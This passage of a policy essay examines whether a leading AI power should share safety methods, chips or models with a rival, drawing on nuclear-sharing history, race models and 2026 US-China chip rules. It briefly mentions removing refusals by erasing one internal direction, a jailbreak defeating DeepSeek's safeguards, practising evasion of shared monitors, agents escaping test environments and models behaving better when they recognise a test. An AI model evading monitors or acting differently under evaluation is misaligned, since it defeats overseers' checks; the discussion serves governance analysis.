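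The suppliers' own interests also made them reluctant to enforce their conditions. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann argues that governments use nuclear aid to improve relations with allies, limit adversaries' influence and secure oil. France and Italy sold nuclear technology to Iraq in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union helped Libya. A supplier that cuts off a customer for cheating loses what it hoped to gain from the deal, and another supplier may take its place. When the United States stopped fuelling India's Tarapur plant in the early 1980s, France took over, though the plant stayed under safeguards.

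### Did sharing make reactors safer?

In some cases it probably did. In the late 1950s an American company, General Atomic, designed a research reactor called TRIGA for inexperienced users. Its fuel slows the chain reaction as it heats up, even if somebody pulls out all the control rods. Dozens of universities and laboratories around the world installed one. A country that bought a TRIGA was surely safer than one that improvised its own first reactor. Stafford and Trager also credit the IAEA with helping treaty members make their nuclear activities safer and more secure.

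But many of the receiving countries wouldn't have had a reactor without foreign help, so the help created a risk of accidents there. The highly enriched fuel created a separate danger, because a thief could use it in a bomb. In 1978 the United States started a programme to convert research reactors to fuel that is useless for weapons, and it later spent years bringing the old fuel home. The IAEA could advise on safety but had no general power to order a government to fix or close a dangerous plant. The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a design that the Soviet Union had developed for its own use. After an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975, the Soviet authorities didn't tell the operators of their other plants what had gone wrong.

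### Why two rivals are a different case

Most countries that received American aid weren't trying to overtake the United States, and many depended on it for protection. Even if Sweden had built a bomb with American help, it wouldn't have become the leading nuclear power. The AI proposals that cite Atoms for Peace as a model often involve a much stronger recipient, such as China. China doesn't rely on American protection, and its government might win the AI race by cheating on a deal.

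The nuclear conditions also worked in the opposite way from those in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader keeps its promise because the laggard can always start racing again. Taiwan and Sweden were receivers, and they kept their promises because they had become dependent on the giver. A rival would foresee that dependence and probably refuse it, as India in effect did by choosing a reactor it could fuel itself.

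Soviet aid to China comes closer to sharing with a rival, though it included military help and the two countries were allies when it began. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China technical data and a sample atomic bomb, and Soviet experts helped build a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Relations then worsened. In June 1959 the Soviet government refused to deliver the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and finished the work without the experts. Its first bomb, tested in October 1964, used uranium from the Lanzhou plant. Less than five years later, Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border.

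## Is it safer to share only safety technology?

The Soviet Union couldn't take back the uranium plant it had helped China build. A leader could try to avoid this problem by sharing only technology that prevents accidents. Its rival would become less likely to cause a shared disaster, and the leader would keep its lead. In the earlier example, safety tools that cut the laggard's risk from 10% to 5% would lower the total risk from 11.8% to 6.9% if nothing else changed.

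But a laggard given safer technology might use it more boldly, or spend the effort it saves on going faster. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams give up speed to be safer, shows how the second could happen. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.4 and a method that adds 0.1 to a system's safety without slowing development, and the laggard's enmity is 0.8. The leader can then act as if its lead were 0.5, so its safety is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If it shares the method with the laggard, that extra advantage disappears and the leader's safety drops to 0.50. The model overstates the case against sharing because its laggard never wins, so making the laggard safer prevents no disasters. Still, it shows that a gain in safety that doesn't slow a team down can help it in a race as much as a gain in capability.

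### When a safer technology gets more use

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car ahead more closely. Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation in a race can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safety improvements if competitors aren't yet using the riskiest technology.

Their example uses the technology mentioned earlier whose weaker version ends the race half the time and whose stronger version does so 95% of the time. Using a version one level below the best a state can build carries a 5% risk of disaster. Each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a knowledge level. Stafford and colleagues then vary the risk of full use, meaning use of the most powerful version a state can build. With enmity at 0.3, the states' behaviour changes at two points:

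- If full use has more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state uses the technology while one is behind. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both switch to full use.
- Below about 17%, both make full use of the technology at every stage.

The table gives the chance that a race with a leader and a laggard ever ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules and these settings.

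| Risk each time a state makes full use | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 32% |
| 22% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 11% | 12% | 12% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Suppose a new safety method cuts the risk of full use from 22% to 11%. At an enmity of 0.3, the total risk rises from 3.7% to 12%, because both states start using a version they had been avoiding. At an enmity of 0.6, they were already using it, so the total risk falls from 24% to 12%.

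High enmity therefore removes the problem for this technology, but not for every technology. At an enmity of 0.6, the same jump happens at higher levels of danger, when the risk of full use drops below about 34% and then 31%. Once both states make full use at every stage, any further improvement in safety lowers the total risk, but it may not make up for the earlier increase. At an enmity of 0.3, reducing the risk of full use to 5% still leaves the total risk above the original 3.7%.

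The table also implies that sharing safety methods could cancel the benefit of any trust it builds. When full use carries a 22% risk, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 would by itself lower the total risk from 24% to 3.7%. If the shared method also halves the risk of full use, the total is 12%, the same as if the method had been shared but relations had not improved.

Stafford and colleagues suggest two ways safety research could still help. Researchers could sometimes wait to share results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, or they could make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. The second approach can also lead to risk compensation. With enmity at 0.3 and the risk from full use at 22%, cutting the weaker version's risk from 5% to 2% lowers the total risk only from 3.7% to 3.2%, because the leader starts using that version instead of waiting. Cutting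 it to 1% lowers the total risk to 1.6%.

Their real-world concern is autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding because they fear terrible mistakes. A partial safety improvement might convince governments that the weapons were safe enough while large risks remained. In the model, however, both states receive a safety improvement at the same time, whereas a leader that shares its own method has probably been using it already. If so, sharing could change only the laggard's behaviour.

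### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. The Soviet Union received the idea but no hardware, and it promised nothing in return. It later had its own coded controls, but public evidence doesn't show how much the American disclosure contributed.

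A simple lock was easy to describe, but later ones were part of a weapon's internal circuits and could disable it after several wrong codes, so explaining them might have revealed how American warheads worked. This was partly why the Clinton administration decided not to share the technology with China in the early 1990s. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares several such decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that complexity matters because specialists can't pass on a sophisticated safety system without working closely together, which requires trust. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the locks, that past contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

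The United States faced the question again over Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, but not the American locks. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks, and Pakistan feared that the locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling its own weapons. Pakistan also restricted access to its sites, so American officials had trouble checking how it used the aid. Pakistan says it has since developed its own codes.

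Locks might also have led to risk compensation in Pakistan. Outside analysts believed the country stored its warheads in pieces, which made them slow to use but hard to steal. A government with good locks might feel safe keeping its weapons assembled and moving them around in a crisis. Something like this may have happened in Europe, where the locks eased objections in the US Congress to stationing so many weapons on allied territory. The American stockpile there grew to about 7,300 in 1971. But the build-up had started before the locks arrived, so they may have made little difference to its size.

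Russia received far more help in the 1990s, when it was short of money and the United States feared that Russian nuclear material would go missing. American programmes paid for fences, accounting systems, stronger containers and safer railway wagons. These changed practice at many sites, whereas no one has shown that McNaughton's speech had a comparable effect. But relations still worsened, and Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014.

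American cooperation with China had a similar history. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. This ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Relations recovered enough for the two governments to open a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. If the earlier work reduced enmity, the effect was too weak to survive the wider rivalry, though that work may have preserved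 useful contacts.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to research ways of shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. He thought of it as protection that everyone could have, but Gorbachev saw it as a threat. An effective system would have given the United States a first-strike advantage, according to the Nuclear Museum. The country could have attacked first and then blocked whatever retaliation was left. A rival can therefore see a technology as a source of superiority even if its owner sees it as a safety measure.

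Reagan made the offer in person at Reykjavik in October 1986, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said he would agree right then to a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence, in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously. He said the United States wouldn't give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others wouldn't receive the benefits.

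He seems to have meant it. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show him telling his advisers that sharing had been part of the plan from the start. But there was no working system to share. Talking points from that month, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, describe a programme to show by the early 1990s that effective defences were feasible. The terms were also demanding. In a *Memorandum for the Record* from June 1986, Weinberger, the defence secretary, proposed making deployment depend on the verified elimination of all nuclear weapons. The United States would then offer the defence to the Soviet Union and the world once it knew the system worked.

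In July 1986 Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, reported a deeper problem in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. An interagency study had concluded that, under a proposal for joint American and Soviet control of space-based defences, the Soviet Union might secretly stop the system from working or learn enough to defeat it. The study's criteria for sharing were hard to satisfy together. Sharing had to show credibly that the United States didn't want superiority, comply with American limits on technology transfer, and leave the system invulnerable to countermeasures.

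Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, explained the conflict in a February 1987 memorandum with the same title. The Soviet Union would believe in shared control only if it could check that nobody had rigged the system. Checking would probably require access to the computer programming, which would help Soviet engineers develop countermeasures. They could also learn about the American early-warning satellites that guided the interceptors. The openness needed to make the offer believable would therefore have weakened the defence.

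The United States never transferred the technology. Gorbachev wanted research on it confined to laboratories for ten years, and the Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement. The two leaders nevertheless signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to missile defence. Relations improved without any sharing, so the case provides little evidence about whether the offer would have reduced enmity if Gorbachev had believed it.

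### Which AI safety methods also make models more capable?

Some AI safety methods also make models more useful, whereas a coded lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers use it to teach models both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. If a leader had shared the method when no one else knew it, it would have given away a large commercial advantage. Chinese developers have now used it for years, so sharing the basic technique today would hardly affect the gap.

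Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has less direct effects on capability. It aims to let developers check what a model is doing without relying on its answers. But understanding a model can also suggest how to build a better one. Researchers designing H3, an alternative to the standard design of language models, tested their ideas in 2022 on tasks based partly on Anthropic's interpretability work. Interpretability can also make safeguards easier to remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that erasing one pattern of internal activity stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other skills.

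Evaluation tools vary more than either of these in how much they could help a rival. A questionnaire about a company's emergency plans doesn't make any model more capable, but a realistic hacking test with automatic scoring could, because a developer can let a model practise on it thousands of times and reward each success. Even if nobody trains on a test, a laggard can learn from it which skills the leader considers important. If the leader also shared its own scores, the laggard would learn the size of the lead.

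Measuring safety separately from capability is difficult too. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capabilities. A rival could therefore report progress on safety just by training a stronger model, and a leader that judged its aid by such scores might believe the aid was improving safety when it wasn't.

Monitoring tools, which watch a model in use and flag dangerous behaviour, probably add the least capability of any software a leader could share. But they raise the problem Carlucci described. A Chinese lab would want to inspect an American monitor for hidden backdoors before connecting it to its systems, and anyone who can examine a monitor closely can also practise getting past it. If American labs relied on the same monitor, sharing it would expose their own defences.

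RAND warns that helping China make its AI safer could also help it advance, and suggests that sharing risk-management protocols and incident reports may be safer than technical cooperation. Such protocols and reports are the closest equivalents to McNaughton's speech. If a company reports that its agents escaped through a badly configured test environment, a rival learns what to check but doesn't get a better agent, provided the report leaves out how the agents were built. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* is somewhat more open to technical work, and favours shared protocols and research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system. Researchers from the United States, China and other countries took a similar approach in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which identifies safety research that competitors have a common interest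 in sharing.

Risk compensation is harder to predict for AI companies than for the states in Stafford and colleagues' model. A company that won't release a powerful model without adequate safeguards may release it sooner if a rival supplies them, while one that would release it anyway only becomes safer. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek in 2025 suggest that it was closer to the second kind, since a common jailbreak got past the safeguards of even its most secure model. Better refusal training would probably have reduced misuse of that model, though less than for a closed one, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Those tests don't show how DeepSeek would respond to a better method of controlling a much more capable system. If a developer is holding back because it fears losing control, a method that only partly works could be the most dangerous kind to share.

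## What could be shared in AI, and would the conditions hold?

Tools for controlling AI are among the smaller things a leader could offer a rival. The leader could also let the rival use its best models, rent or sell it chips, hand over a finished model, or explain how to train better ones. The table compares these options by how much each would help the rival catch up and how much control the leader would keep.

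| What the leader shares | Effect on the gap | Can the leader take it back? | Can the leader see how the rival uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Small at first, larger if the rival trains on the answers | Yes, within minutes | Mostly: it sees each question and answer, but not always the purpose |
| Rented computing power | Moderate, and the rival keeps whatever it trains | Yes | Partly: it sees how many chips run and for how long |
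| Chips | Moderate, for as long as the chips last | No, though it can stop later deliveries | Only by visiting or tracking them |
| Model weights | Closes the gap to that model at once | No | No |
| Algorithms | Possibly large, and improves every later model | No | No |

A hosted model never leaves the developer's data centre, so the developer can block a customer at any time. The customer then keeps only the answers it has saved. The developer can also watch for signs of distillation, such as very many similar questions, but a rival can spread its questions over many accounts or go through another company.

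A model's weights can be stored in a file. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a single drive. A rival that had promised to delete the file could do so in front of inspectors and keep a copy somewhere else. An algorithm is even harder to take back, since it may fit on a few pages or in an engineer's memory.

Weights go out of date. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 index points a year. At that pace, a model that matched the frontier when the leader shared it would be about seven points behind six months later, unless the rival improved it. An algorithm keeps its value longer because the rival can apply it to each new model.

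The Institute for Progress estimates that having 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs would give American labs a 13-month lead, which roughly indicates how much chips and algorithms could matter. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, doubling the Chinese labs' computing power would shorten it by about three months. Giving them an algorithm that American labs already use, and that gets the same results from half as many chips, would shorten it by the same amount.

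### What would the leader want in return?

Most proposals for sharing AI have been aimed at friendly or neutral countries. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI and then use it to win over other countries. Military superiority would be "the stick", and "the carrot" would be a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay). Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. He expected that the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

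The condition for sharing in this plan is political support, which has little to do with how carefully a country develops AI. The plan could also make China more hostile before China gave up. The commentary points out that the coalition would then use the same technology to defeat censorship in autocracies, so the Chinese government might see the offer of technology as another threat. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argues mainly that nobody yet knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build, so the coalition could lose control of them before it won anything.

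*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes conditions closer to what a safety bargain needs. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and preventing countries outside the arrangement from undercutting it. They could enforce the last commitment because they dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A country would therefore have to regulate its AI developers to get the full benefits. But the scheme relies on denying chips to countries that refuse, and a rival that expects to make its own chips within a few years could wait instead of joining.

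The most detailed work on sharing resources, access and profits is the 2025 report by Claire Dennis and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It lists the usual reasons for sharing, including economic growth, sustainable development and helping poorer countries choose their own technological path. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly starts from the billions of people whom AI development may leave out. These are good reasons to share with Kenya or Bangladesh, but those countries, like most recipients under Atoms for Peace, are not about to overtake the United States.

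In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Under this promise, the company that is behind would help the one that is ahead. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

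Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why this promise could help. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of the next competitor, and enmity is 0.8. While OpenAI competes, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13. If OpenAI drops out, that rises to 0.5, before counting OpenAI's help. But OpenAI decides whether a project is close enough to success and careful enough to deserve assistance, so it could always find that its rivals fall short.

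### Selling American chips to China

The closest thing to an open transfer between the two main rivals is the sale of American AI chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had made slow enough to satisfy earlier limits. That summer the administration agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

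The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, the government had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case for the H200, its equivalents and slower chips, on several conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would have served them.
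- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must not be a military or prohibited user, and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export to confirm the chips' technical specifications.

Trump also imposed a 25% duty on importing certain advanced chips into the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for the laboratory tests before going to China, so the duty gives the government a share of the proceeds.

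None of these conditions concerns AI safety. A Chinese buyer doesn't have to test its models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or limit what it trains. The security procedures the rule requires are meant to keep unauthorised people off the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions are meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so they are an attempt to limit how far the gap narrows.

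Sales to China could have been large. Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026) reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million chips, worth over $54 billion. Under the 50% limit, Nvidia could fill all of these orders only after shipping 4 million H200s to American customers. If these chips had doubled the computing power of the leading Chinese labs, the American lead would have shrunk by about three months, by the rough calculation above.

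But the orders didn't guarantee deliveries. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, had already said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Ten months later, Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China. So it seems the United States offered to narrow the gap and China largely declined. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, partly because an American supplier can stop delivering. India chose a reactor it could fuel itself for a similar reason.

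Supporters of the sales argue mainly that they serve American industry's interests. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Sacks hoped that somewhat dated American chips would take customers away from Huawei. Opponents reply that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else, so the sales would give away the main source of the American lead. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for China and have the Commerce Department track chips after export. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and two other committee chairmen want four such measures in the annual defence bill, according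 to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that it makes China more dependent, while opponents argue that it makes China more capable. Neither argument depends on whether the sales would make Chinese labs more careful, which is what matters for the risk of a shared disaster.

### From selling chips to restricting rented ones

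Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

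The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. For example, a data centre in Malaysia needs American permission to start renting its existing chips to a Chinese lab above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The United States can't physically shut down the machines, but operators that ignore the deadline risk losing access to future American chips, The Vanguard USA reports. That threat would be much weaker against a data centre in China that no longer needed American chips.

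Rented chips suit a conditional deal better than sold ones, because an operator can switch them off, whereas the government can't take back chips once they are sold. American policy has done the opposite of what such a deal needs: in January the government opened a way to sell chips to Chinese companies, and in November it restricted rentals. It still reviews rental applications case by case, so it could in principle attach safety conditions to those licences. The November rule also removed a never-enforced export control on the weights of advanced models, but American developers have strong commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret anyway.

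### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on advanced AI, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

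On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned protocols for dealing with autonomous agents that nobody can control, and for keeping cyber and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

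Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to set basic safety limits, but gives no details. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. It isn't clear whether the new dialogue held its own session before the end of November. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

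As of December 2026, the two governments are discussing an exchange of testing practices and warnings, but not a transfer of chips, models or training methods in return for restraint. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump doesn't want to share the American lead, and that experts don't expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results so far may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stafford and Trager's model predicts the same difficulty, because a laggard with a good chance of winning won't trade that chance for technology.

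Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could share even warnings, each would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Any larger deal would need the same reporting system, because a government can't promise that its companies are behaving safely if it doesn't know what they are doing.

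The dispute over chips may hinder sharing. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Bessent said in Shenzhen that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

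### A worked example: renting chips by the quarter

Suppose the two governments wanted to test a small conditional deal with one Chinese developer. The scheme below is hypothetical, but the United States could run it through the licences the November rule already requires.

The developer may rent 20,000 H200s in a data centre in Singapore for three months at a time. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations in three months, roughly three times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the developer keeps to the terms for a year, it may rent twice as many chips.

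In return, the developer declares every training run above an agreed size, wherever it takes place. Before the developer releases a new model or uses it widely inside the company, outside testers check whether it can carry out cyberattacks or escape its controls. The developer also reports serious incidents within three days. The leading American labs accept the same duties, because China would be unlikely to agree otherwise and because the gravest known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

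Checking could be the job of a joint team from the two governments' testing bodies, with a chair from a third country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something broader, a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit developers and could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. In the smaller scheme, the team only establishes whether there has been a breach, and the penalty follows automatically:

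- If the developer reports an incident late, it has to wait another quarter before it can rent more chips.
- If a model fails a safety test, the developer can't release it, and can use the rented chips only to fix it.
- If the developer hides a training run or turns the testers away, the operator shuts off the chips within a day and the developer can't return for a year.

Automatic penalties would make it harder for a government to overlook a breach when it had other priorities, as the United States did when it waived its sanctions on India.

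The penalties deter cheating only while the developer expects to keep renting. Suppose a quarter's rental is worth 10 units to the developer and one secret training run is worth 20. With eight quarters left, it would lose 80 units if the team caught it and ended the deal for good, so a detection chance above 25% would deter it. With four quarters left, the chance would have to exceed 50%. With two left, even certain detection would only cancel out the gain, and with one left, no inspection would deter it. The deal would therefore be weakest when decisive AI seemed close, because few rentals would remain and a secret run would be worth more. Offering ten times as many chips would give the developer more reason to comply, but it would also narrow the gap faster.

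The simplest way for the developer to cheat would be to train a dangerous model on chips in China. The operator in Singapore would see nothing unusual, so the team would have to rely on electricity records, spies and employees willing to talk. The developer could also show the testers a less dangerous version of its model than the one it used, or a model might behave better because it recognised the test. Whatever happened later, the developer would keep every model it had trained on the rented chips.

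The American side could cheat too. The data centre's operator could copy the developer's code or weights and pass them to an American lab. The developer could protect itself by encrypting its work, but then the operator couldn't check whether the developer had described its training runs truthfully. American labs could also hide their own training runs, and would have more chips to hide them on.

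The United States could also press the team to find a breach once its lead was large enough that it no longer worried about a race, or it could end the rentals over something unrelated, such as Taiwan or rare earths. A developer that expected this would use the chips as heavily as it could in the first few quarters and put little effort into safety work that would be useful only if the deal lasted.
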